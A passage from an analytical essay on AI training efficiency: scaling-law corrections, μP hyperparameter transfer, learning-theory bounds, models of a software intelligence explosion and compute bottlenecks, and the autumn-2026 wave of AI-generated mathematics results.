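The remaining errors are smaller still. Developers often find the best split by training models of several sizes on the same budget, fitting a parabola to their losses and reading off its lowest point. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that this gives a wrong answer even on perfect data unless α and β are equal, because the real curve isn't a parabola. They estimate that for Meta's Llama 3 405B the method overestimated the best amount of text by 60% and wasted 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million. Most of that waste seems to come from the model sizes Meta chose to test, since the method wasted only 0.2% in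 a simulation based on the fitted Llama 3 formula.

### Current practice

Developers often depart from the best split on purpose, because it minimizes the loss for a given training budget but ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on about 1,900 tokens per weight. By the corrected formula, a model with 34 billion weights could have reached the same loss with less than a fifth of the training compute. But it would have needed about four times as much compute to run, which matters more for a model that millions of people use. According to Czech and colleagues, developers still often train the largest model in a family close to the best split.

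The figure of 20 tokens per weight also depends on how text is split into tokens and which weights are counted. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) found that the best model size grows in proportion to the number of bytes of text, so a tokenizer that packs more text into each token lowers the best number of tokens per weight. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found that as this fraction shrinks, the best model has more weights in total but uses fewer for each token.

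The original formula also assumes that every token is new, but developers are running short of good text. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), earlier experiments showed that a model can train on the same text about four times with almost no loss of quality, and that the gains from repetition end at around 40 passes. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) added an overfitting penalty to the formula. Developers can use their version to work out when to stop repeating the text and use the remaining compute for a larger model. The researchers also found that weight decay about ten times stronger than usual cuts the penalty by about 70%.

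Scaling laws can be badly wrong outside the range of the experiments they are based on. One earlier recipe predicted that, for a dataset of 100 million tokens, the loss would start to rise once the compute budget passed about 10¹⁹ FLOP. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) traced this to flaws in the recipe. Its method, which transfers settings between model sizes and averages the predictions of several models, lowered the loss by more than 0.15.

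### Step sizes that carry over from small models

A developer can try dozens of learning rates (the step sizes used in training) on a small model, but not on a model that costs millions of dollars to train. Under standard settings, the small model's best learning rate doesn't work for the large one and often makes its training diverge. In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived the maximal update parametrization (μP), a set of rules that keeps the best learning rate nearly the same for models of any width (the number of values each layer passes to the next).

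*Tensor Programs V* (2022) illustrates the problem with a tiny network of width n, whose output is x × (u₁v₁ + … + uₙvₙ). In the standard setup, the u's and v's start as random numbers, the u's of about size 1 and the v's of about size 1/√n. The products have random signs and mostly cancel, so before training the output is about the size of x at any width.

1. The gradient for each v is proportional to the matching u. One step of gradient descent therefore adds θu to each v, where θ is a number that doesn't depend on the width.
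2. This changes the output by θx(u₁² + … + uₙ²). Squares can't cancel, and each averages 1, so the change is about θxn. If it is 0.1 at width 100, it is 10 at width 10,000.
3. The same step adds θv to each u. This changes the output by θx(v₁² + … + vₙ²), which is only about θx at any width. The v's are therefore learning n times faster than the u's.
4. μP divides the step size for the v's by n, multiplies the step size for the u's by n, and starts the v's at about 1/n instead of 1/√n. Each set now changes the output by about θx, whatever the width.

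For a Transformer trained with AdamW, similar reasoning gives a step size proportional to 1/n for the hidden matrices, which add up n terms, and a constant step size for the embeddings, which don't. If a developer uses one step size for the whole model, either the hidden layers become unstable or the embeddings hardly learn.

The developer can then tune a narrow model and copy its settings to a wide one. *Tensor Programs V* tuned a model with 40 million weights and used the settings for a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The search used 7% as much compute as training the large model once, whereas searching on the large model would have required a full training run for every setting tried. The resulting model beat the published model of the same size and was about as good as one twice as large. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the new model also encoded word positions differently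 and used more precise arithmetic.

Later work extended the method beyond width. *Don't be lazy* (2025) made settings carry over from 2 layers to 128, and *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) did the same for the number and size of experts. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) replaced AdamW with Muon and found that the best step size stayed the same from 0.24 billion to 8 billion weights. Developers still need to correct separately for the length of training. In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), the best step size was inversely proportional to the cube root of training length, so a run eight times as long needs half the step size.

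The evidence that μP works is stronger than the explanation of why it works. The derivation assumes that the width is much larger than the number of training steps, but in practice the reverse is true. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) tested all 16 combinations of the four changes that μP makes to a standard Transformer, and found that almost all the benefit came from giving the embeddings a larger step size. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) found that step sizes carry over well in long runs only with a particular form of weight decay, which the original theory didn't cover.

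Developers can also use experiments instead of theory. *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) fitted formulas for the best step size and batch size to the results of 1,800 training runs. The runs took the equivalent of 200,000 hours on one Nvidia H800 chip. At two dollars an hour, that would cost $400,000, a lot for a university but very little for a company about to start a billion-dollar run.

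### Whether theory has led or followed

μP is the clearest case in which a derivation came first and developers then adopted it. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls it a notable achievement of modern deep learning theory. There are a few smaller examples. The usual rule for the size of a network's starting weights, which shrink as 1/√width, follows from the central limit theorem, and the polynomials inside the latest versions of Muon come from approximation theory.

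The largest advances came from experiments. Google researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017 after finding that it translated better and trained faster than competing models, which no theorem had predicted. Gundlach and colleagues credit the switch to Transformers with most of the efficiency gain up to 2023. Normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a network during training, is an even better example because its first explanation was wrong. The inventors of batch normalization argued in 2015 that it works by keeping each layer's inputs stable. In 2018, researchers at MIT deliberately made the inputs unstable again, and the networks still trained about as well.

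Scaling laws are also mainly an experimental discovery. Theory did suggest the form of Hoffmann's formula, but for simple networks and standard training methods it suggested exponents of 1/2 for both model size and data. Hoffmann's fit gave 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. If both exponents were 1/2, a developer would need 16 times the compute to halve the part of the loss above E. With the exponents that Besiroglu's team found, it takes about 49 times. A developer relying on the theory would have been right to grow model size and data together, but would have greatly overestimated how much extra compute reduces the loss.

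Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are optimistic about the field, but they concede that developers found most of their methods by trial and error and use little theory in their daily work. They compare this to the steam engine, which engineers built before anyone had worked out thermodynamics. The comparison may be right, and it suggests that theory could become much more useful later. So far, though, a company that ignored all theory published since 2017 would probably have lost some efficiency but not fallen far behind.

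### Predicting the exponents

A theory that predicted the exponents would tell a developer in advance what more data is worth. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, came close for small models. They assumed that a model learns mainly by using words further and further back in the text, and they needed only two measurements:

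1. The correlation between two tokens that are n places apart falls roughly as n^(−r). In a dataset of D tokens, random noise in this correlation is about 1/√D, so a model can detect the correlation only up to a distance of about D^(1/(2r)).
2. The remaining uncertainty about the next token falls roughly as n^(−s) towards its limit as the model takes n earlier tokens into account.
3. Putting the distance from the first step into the second gives an excess loss proportional to D^(−s/(2r)).

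For TinyStories, a collection of simple AI-written stories, r is 0.88 and s is 0.325, so the predicted exponent is 0.185 ± 0.013. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141 ± 0.025. Doubling the data should therefore reduce the excess loss by about 12% for TinyStories and 9% for Wikipedia. The exponents measured in training matched these predictions within the margins of error over most of the range tested.

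This is impressive because nobody adjusted the theory to fit the loss curves. But the models in these experiments could use only a few tens of earlier tokens, while current models handle more than 100,000. The theory also applies only when data is the bottleneck. And Cagnetta's team had to train language models on the text to measure s, so the prediction still requires training runs.

Liu and Gore (2026) give a different explanation of the exponents in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They argue that the exponents are the same for nearly all text. The loss should fall as D^(−1/3) because of how gradients shrink as a model becomes confident in its predictions. It should also fall as 1/width and 1/depth. The number of weights, N, grows as width² × depth, so if width and depth grow together, the loss falls as N^(−1/3). With the best split of compute C between model size and data, N and D both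 grow as √C, and the loss above E falls as C^(−1/6).

This fits the Chinchilla data fairly well, since the original estimate of the data exponent (0.28) and the corrected one (0.37) fall on either side of 1/3. Cagnetta's team measured exponents only about half as large, perhaps because their models weren't short of weights or training time. But if Liu and Gore are right, exponents shouldn't depend much on the text, so at least one of the two explanations is probably incomplete. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, October 2026) still described explanations from first principles as limited even in simple settings.

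### What impossibility theorems are good for

Some theorems about learning show what no method can do. The best known is the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose an input is three bits long, so there are eight possible inputs, and a learner has seen the correct yes-or-no label for six of them. The other two inputs can have four combinations of labels, and the six known labels fit all four equally well. Averaged over those four combinations, every method, including a Transformer or a coin toss, gets one of the two labels right.

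An oracle therefore can't supply a method that learns well from every possible kind of data, so there is no point in asking for one. The theorem matters less for language models because real text, unlike a random table of labels, has patterns, and a learning method needs to exploit only the patterns that occur. Simon and colleagues point to regularities that many datasets share, such as Zipf's law, which describes how word frequencies fall from the most common word to the rarest.

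Sample lower bounds give the minimum number of examples that a task requires. Suppose a model has to learn d unrelated yes-or-no facts, and each example reveals one of them. If it has seen 80% of the facts, it can guess the rest and get half of those right on average, for a total of 90%. No method can average 90% with fewer than 0.8d examples. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proves that any method for learning a simple class of next-token predictors with d inputs needs a number of examples at least proportional to d, even if each example includes all the intermediate steps of reasoning. Others had already shown that a number proportional to d is enough, so researchers can stop looking for a method that improves on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026)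 proves upper and lower bounds of this kind for Transformers.

These bounds complement the Occam bound, which gives a number of examples that is always enough. Neither kind helps a developer much in choosing a dataset, because both describe the worst case. But they do rule out some answers an oracle might give. For example, a method for recovering unrelated facts from text that doesn't mention them can't work, even if the mathematics looks sound.

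The bounds also leave room for answers that improve scaling. The known worst-case limit would allow the data term in Hoffmann's formula to fall as fast as 1/√D, but the measured exponent is well below 1/2. Hoffmann's team suggested that future methods should try to raise the exponents for both data and model size. An answer that did so would become more valuable with every increase in compute, whereas a developer can gain only once from a better split of compute between the two.

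### What an oracle could work out without data

Simon and colleagues note that nothing about the training process is hidden. A developer can write down the network, the loss and the optimizer exactly, and only the data is hard to describe simply. An oracle without data could therefore derive results that depend on the network and the optimizer. μP is the best example, since its derivation uses no facts about language. The flaw in the parabola method is another example, because Czech's team could demonstrate it with the formula alone.

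AI systems are already contributing to learning theory. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra found a construction used in *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026), a paper on when a program can learn to generate new examples of a concept. The paper's other ideas came from people. The construction is far from practical advice for developers, but finding it required no training runs.

Even μP needed experiments to become useful. *Tensor Programs V* found that the best step size nearly stops changing once a network is a few hundred units wide, while the loss keeps improving at much larger widths. If the best step size had settled as slowly as the loss, developers couldn't have used a small model to choose it for a large one. The theory didn't predict this difference, and *Tensor Programs V* left it as an open question.

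The best split of compute between weights and training tokens is harder to derive without data. In Liu and Gore's theory the exponents are known in advance, but the best number of tokens per weight is the cube of the ratio between two coefficients, which developers have to measure. A 26% error in that ratio doubles the answer, so a developer who knew the exponents exactly still couldn't tell whether to use 20 tokens per weight or 40. Developers already know the usual figure, so an oracle that repeated it from published papers wouldn't help them.

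A user can get around this by including measurements in the question. The table that Besiroglu's team used had only 240 rows, each with a model size, an amount of compute and a loss. To an operator it would look like an ordinary curve-fitting problem, and it is tiny compared with the nine gigabytes of examples in the spam-filter question. But it was enough to correct the figure of 70 tokens per weight. Following that figure would have wasted about 15% of the compute in a run the size of Gopher's.

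## Whether the gains compound

A faster kernel, a better optimizer and a better split of compute between model size and training text each bring a one-time saving in compute. Gains compound only if the resulting stronger AI finds the next improvement sooner than people would have, and this repeats. Published estimates disagree on whether this software feedback loop is strong enough for progress to accelerate by itself. The loop is weaker for an AI that only answers questions, since people still have to write the code and run the experiments.

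### How fast AI software has improved

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, still the usual starting point, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Newer estimates vary widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only 1.6-fold progress a year if the training data and model size stay fixed. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold for catch-up progress, the yearly reduction in the compute needed to match a level that some model has already reached. Catching up is easier than leading because a developer can train a small model on a stronger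 model's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute.

The estimates are rough because developers often don't publish their training compute, and because tests become too easy within a few years. Researchers may have to draw a trend through a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar scores and about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would give a 240-million-fold improvement in training efficiency over a year.

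Epoch AI also suspects that most of the progress comes from better training data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 share much of their design, but they came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold efficiency gain each year would make the newer model about a million times as efficient. If better data explains most of that difference, a mathematics oracle could supply only a small part of the progress. It can't identify which web pages are worth training on, although its checked proofs might make good training data.

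### Two changes account for most of the gain

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern Transformer, swapped individual components for older versions, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most components made less than a twofold difference. The combined gain was also smaller than the formula for effective compute suggests. Multiplying the individual results gives a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

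They then extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer contributes a factor of 352, the corrected split between model size and amount of training text a factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted a factor of 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the first two make up 88% of the total.

The value of both changes depends on scale. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold at an easy target loss to 29-fold at a harder one, so some of the measured progress came from using more computing power. The team extrapolates that a series of ever larger Transformers of one fixed design becomes 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but no more efficient when compared with a slightly older Transformer.

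These results are suggestive, but the largest model in the scaling experiments had only 29 million weights. The extrapolation to 2023 covers roughly a 100,000-fold increase in compute, so a small error in the LSTM's scaling exponent would change the total a lot.

### When progress speeds up

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, explains the feedback loop with a toy example. A software intelligence explosion is progress that accelerates through better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. In the example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months,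 so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

If each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. These times add up to 8 months, so in the model, infinitely many doublings happen within that time. Physical limits would stop the process first. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

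The general version is a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dS/dt = c × R^λ × S^(1−β).

S is the level of software, measured as algorithmic efficiency, R is the amount of research, and c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much additional research speeds up progress. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become as software gets better.

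Dividing by S gives the growth rate, c × R^λ × S^(−β). If AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed, doubling S doubles the number of AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ−β), so it rises as S grows only if λ is larger than β.

Suppose an oracle's answer improves software by 10%. This multiplies the growth rate by 1.1^(λ−β).

| λ − β | Growth rate after a 10% gain | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
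|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.97 times as high | 1.23 times as long |
| 0 | unchanged | the same |
| +0.2 | 1.02 times as high | 0.87 times as long |

Even a 2% or 3% difference in the growth rate builds up over time. If the first doubling takes six months and λ − β is +0.2, the modeled quantity reaches infinity in under four years.

A one-off gain can make an explosion happen slightly earlier, but it can't cause one. Nothing else in the model changes over time, so when growth is threefold a year, a 10% gain makes everything that follows happen about a month earlier, whether growth is accelerating or slowing. By the same calculation, the 1% that AlphaEvolve saved on training Gemini makes it happen about three days earlier.

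### An oracle among human researchers

The assumption that R grows in proportion to S doesn't fit a company whose only AI is an oracle. People there choose the questions, turn the answers into code and run the trials. Suppose the oracle's answers replace a fifth of the work of developing a new training method, and the oracle does that fifth k times as fast as people. By Amdahl's law, which also limited the value of AlphaEvolve's kernel, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

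1 / (0.8 + 0.2/k).

The factor is 1.11 when k = 2 and 1.22 when k = 10. Even instant answers can't raise it above 1.25, because the other four fifths of the work takes as long as before. One fifth is only an example, since nobody seems to have measured the real share. If the share were half, the limit would be 2.

The limit also weakens the feedback. Making the oracle 1% faster speeds up the project by 0.2% when the oracle is as fast as people, but by only about 0.02% when it is ten times as fast. Let r be λ/β, so that progress accelerates under full automation if r is above 1. If the oracle does only a fifth of the work, r would have to be above 5 at the beginning for progress to accelerate, and above 40 once the oracle is ten times as fast as people. Every estimate of r for AI software given below is less than 5.

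*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* analyses a similar case, in which AI improves one part of the software and another part stays the same. Progress accelerates for a while and then stalls, which the paper calls a growth spurt. The same can happen when there is little room for improvement, as with kernels that already run close to a chip's peak speed.

A domain restriction doesn't weaken the loop much, though. The paper separates narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue. An oracle that is excellent at mathematics and programming but can't run a business has most of the capabilities the loop requires.

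The limit rises if AI agents do the remaining work. It goes from 1.25 to 10 if people still do a tenth of the work, and disappears if they do none. A company could keep the oracle confined to answering mathematical questions and use ordinary coding agents to implement and test its answers. A restriction on the oracle doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't cover the company's other AI systems. Whether progress then accelerates depends on the value of r and on how much the shortage of chips holds back experiments.

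### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from past growth rates. If software improves at a steady rate, the growth in R^λ must offset the growth in S^β, so r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that both triple every year, which makes r equal to 1. The assumption about research is rough and relies on recent growth in staff and chips. The one about software is at least as shaky, and the result depends heavily on it.

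| Source of the estimate | Yearly improvement in software | r if research triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 0.43 |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1-fold | 0.68 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The forecast therefore depends on which estimate of past progress is used. Software progress slows after full automation under the low estimates and accelerates under Epoch AI's.

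Forethought also uses evidence from other fields. In image recognition, r was about 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. It was 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (choosing the best plan under a set of linear constraints) and 3.5 for programs that solve satisfiability problems. Forethought then raises its best guess to between 1 and 4 to account for improvements that let AI do new things rather than do old things more efficiently. It lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware would stay fixed in a software explosion, whereas it grew quickly during the years the estimates cover. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) puts the chance that the software loop alone would drive accelerating progress at about 50%, assuming no human obstacles such as regulation.

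The adjustment for fixed hardware may be too small. If Gundlach's team is right, much of the past improvement came from running the same few designs on more compute, which can't happen when the number of chips is fixed. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, where the gain may have been only 20-fold over the whole period, the same calculation gives an r of about a quarter. That is probably too pessimistic, since few researchers were trying to get the most out of such small runs, and AI researchers with no new chips would have a strong reason to try. But it shows that the historical record is weak evidence about r on fixed hardware.

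Anson Ho considers both corrections in an analysis for Epoch AI. Faster measured progress makes an explosion more likely, and the dependence on scale makes it less likely. Ho concludes that an explosion is less likely than he used to think, but doesn't rule it out.

### A calibration from 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also tries to measure how strong the loop is now, when AI does only part of the work. It multiplies three numbers, and progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1:

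1. The return to research, which is r, and which the paper sets to 1.
2. The increase in research productivity for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI models.
3. The number of points a model gains when software becomes more efficient. This is about 6.5 for each 2.7-fold improvement.

The second number must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. The paper estimates it using a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. The model available when Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025 scored 16 points lower than Claude Opus 4.8. If productivity grew fourfold over those 16 points, it grew by about 9% per point. The product of the two numbers is then 0.56, so the loop is a little over half as strong as it would need to be.

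This estimate puts the loop below the threshold, but it could be too high or too low. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and making engineers four times as productive doesn't make research four times as fast, since experiments take up much of the time and money. A lower productivity figure would put the loop even further below the threshold. However, the return per point seems to be rising, so an average over the whole period may understate what the latest models add. The result also depends on r, which is 2.1 if software improves tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses. The product is then 1.18, which is above the threshold. The calibration is useful for showing what developers should measure, but it doesn't settle whether progress is about to accelerate.

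Two of the paper's coauthors work at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, and discuss the paper in a separate note. METR (2026) finds none of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. This seems like a fair reading of the numbers.

Progress could also accelerate with a weaker software loop if AI helps elsewhere. Better AI can design better chips, and the money it earns can pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors was enough to make growth explode within six years.

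### Whether experiments run out of compute

The best objection to a software explosion is that AI research is experimental. Researchers have to train models to see what works, and a million AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and the rest to final training runs.

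Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, examines this objection with a formula economists use for factories:

speed of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

K is the compute for experiments and L is the amount of thinking, and both are 1 today. If ρ is negative, a shortage of either one holds back progress. As L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and the speed approaches 2^(−1/ρ). With ρ = −0.4, a value estimated for American manufacturing, unlimited thinking makes progress at most 5.7 times as fast. With ρ = −0.2 the limit is 32, and with ρ = −0.1 it is 1,024. (The oracle's limit of 1.25 comes from the same formula with ρ = −1 and weights of 0.8 and 0.2.)

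Davidson thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. One reason is that the economic estimates come from settings where labour per machine varied by a factor of about two, while an explosion would involve factors of thousands or more. Another is that factories hired more workers, whereas AI researchers would also become smarter and think faster. Davidson also finds it implausible that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only sixfold. This last argument relies mostly on intuition, and he admits that a sceptic could accept the low limit.

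Another reply is that researchers need experiments, and compute matters only because it is used to run them. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Doubling S then doubles both the amount of thinking and the number of experiments, so research doubles too, whatever the value of ρ. Progress again accelerates if r is above 1.

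The sceptic can answer that progress depends on experiments close to the size of the largest models, and better software doesn't increase the number of those. Davidson points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. Researchers have therefore been able to run fewer and fewer experiments near the largest size, but progress hasn't slowed. This is a good point, but it is weaker than it looks, because if much of the measured progress came from scaling up a few designs, as Gundlach's team argues, it could have continued even while a shortage of large experiments was holding back new ideas.

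*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) fits two versions of the factory formula to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Thinking could easily replace compute in the first version, but not in the second, which measures experiments relative to the size of the largest models. The data don't resolve the dispute, because the answer depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones.

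Small experiments seem to be reliable for some questions, but nobody can say in advance which ones. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. The rules for transferring step sizes from small models to large ones also work well. But SOAP worked on a small model and then failed on a larger one, and tests of Muon have given conflicting results on whether its advantage lasts as models grow.

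### Time, duplication and easy gains

Extra chips let a company run more experiments at once, but they don't necessarily finish a single experiment sooner, because each training step has to wait for the one before it. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that most models of the feedback loop miss this by assuming that doubling the number of researchers always helps by the same proportion. Trammell adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work in parallel, which rises as technology improves. If the limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, it makes no difference. If it rises more slowly, an explosion takes longer, and if it rises slowly enough, automation speeds up growth but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

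AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than human ones, because every copy can start with the same knowledge and share its results immediately. But copies tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have done more for quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein could have in the same time.

Long training runs cause a similar delay. If each new generation of AI takes months to train, the loop can't complete a cycle any faster. Forethought argues that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, for example, they could cut the run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for a stronger model. This would work, but it leaves less of each gain for improving the model.

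There is also some direct evidence of diminishing returns. METR let AI agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and compared their spending with the cost of human contributions. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares the agents to apple pickers who quickly take everything within reach. One contest with a tiny model is limited evidence, and newer agents may get further, but the result is a reason not to assume that doubling AI effort doubles progress.

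The two sides' forecasts are closer than their arguments suggest. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could increase effective compute 100,000-fold in less than a year. Ho, who thinks compute bottlenecks will probably be strong, gives software progress of that size about a 15% chance. Even 15% is high enough to matter a great deal to anyone deciding how to use an oracle.

Better evidence would help more than better models. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill call for direct tests. For example, AI companies could randomly assign some teams more staff and others more compute, then compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that without better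 data it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion or to rule one out in advance.

### Answers that replace experiments

If compute for experiments is the bottleneck, the most valuable answers make experiments unnecessary. In the factory formula with ρ = −0.4 and unlimited thinking, progress is 5.7 times as fast as today, and more thinking adds nothing. A kernel that makes every experiment 10% faster raises the factor to 6.2. A theory that correctly predicts the results of half the experiments frees half the compute for others, which raises the factor to 11.3. If the theory predicts nine out of ten results, the factor is 57. Faster kernels can't achieve this, because they can't exceed the chip's peak speed.

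The same is true for an oracle whose users are people. Suppose a project consists of 20% mathematics, 50% experiments and 30% programming and other work. If the oracle does the mathematics instantly, the project runs 1.25 times as fast. If its answers also make half of the experiments unnecessary, 55% of the original work remains, and the project runs 1.8 times as fast.

In the growth equation, the 10% kernel gain raises S once and puts the developer about a month ahead. A theory that halves the number of experiments behind each improvement raises the constant multiplier c, which speeds up every later improvement. If experiments are the only bottleneck and λ is 0.5, progress becomes about 41% faster. Growth still doesn't accelerate, because λ and β are unchanged. It would accelerate only if each generation of AI replaced a larger share of the experiments than the last.

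The best existing example of theory making experiments smaller is μP, which lets developers run trials on a small model instead of a large one. But it covers only a few of the choices developers make, and theory has produced little else like it. Most of the useful results so far have sped up the arithmetic or reduced the number of training steps.

Answers that replace experiments are also harder to check. Anyone can time a faster kernel, and Lean can verify a proof, but the obvious way to check a prediction about a training run is to do the run. Even with a proof that the prediction follows from certain assumptions about the network, the developer would still need to know whether those assumptions hold for a real model. Spot checks would partly solve this problem. A developer who tests one prediction in ten, and finds that they hold, can avoid most of the compute needed to test the other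 nine.

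## Whether abstract fields are the most direct route

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled hundreds of open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. If abstract fields are the shortest route to stronger AI, some of these answers should be useful in training AI systems. So far, none of the published answers seems useful for this. This is evidence against the claim, but it isn't decisive, because nobody chose the problems for their usefulness and a company that found a useful answer might not publish it.

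### The October release

On October 6 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all written by an unreleased model. The model was used much as people would use an oracle. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average compute per result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that this much compute costs $100 to $1,000.

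The model made progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it, or about 9%. OpenAI says the model fully solved 63% of the 372, which is about 234 problems or 6% of those it tried, and settled special cases of another 27%. Most of the results are general proofs, and 78 are counterexamples.

By October 10, 42% of the results had a complete proof in Lean. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, notes that Lean has a good track record but expects people to spend a long time reading and fixing the proofs.

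These doubts matter less for AI training than for mathematics. A developer can test a new training method, and if it saves compute, a gap in the proof makes little difference.

### What followed in October and November

On October 26 OpenAI published its disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis together with results in harmonic analysis and quantum field theory. In November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which describes how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026).

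This is one of the most famous results in mathematics, but it probably won't speed up any computer program. OpenAI had proved a weaker version in October, and Leech and colleagues rated its practicality as "none". That weaker result lets some algorithms, such as a standard test for prime numbers, work without random choices, but these algorithms are already fast with random choices. The same reasoning seems to apply to the full hypothesis.

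Another November result is an algorithm for a practical problem. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects a network, in a number of steps proportional to the network's size. They credit the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Theorists had looked for such an algorithm for decades, but Aaronson points out that a method using random choices was already that fast. The best earlier method without random choices took about n × α(n) steps for a network of size n, where α(n) is at most 4 for any network a computer could store. The new algorithm is therefore at most 4 times faster, ignoring constant factors.

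### Forty results in theoretical computer science

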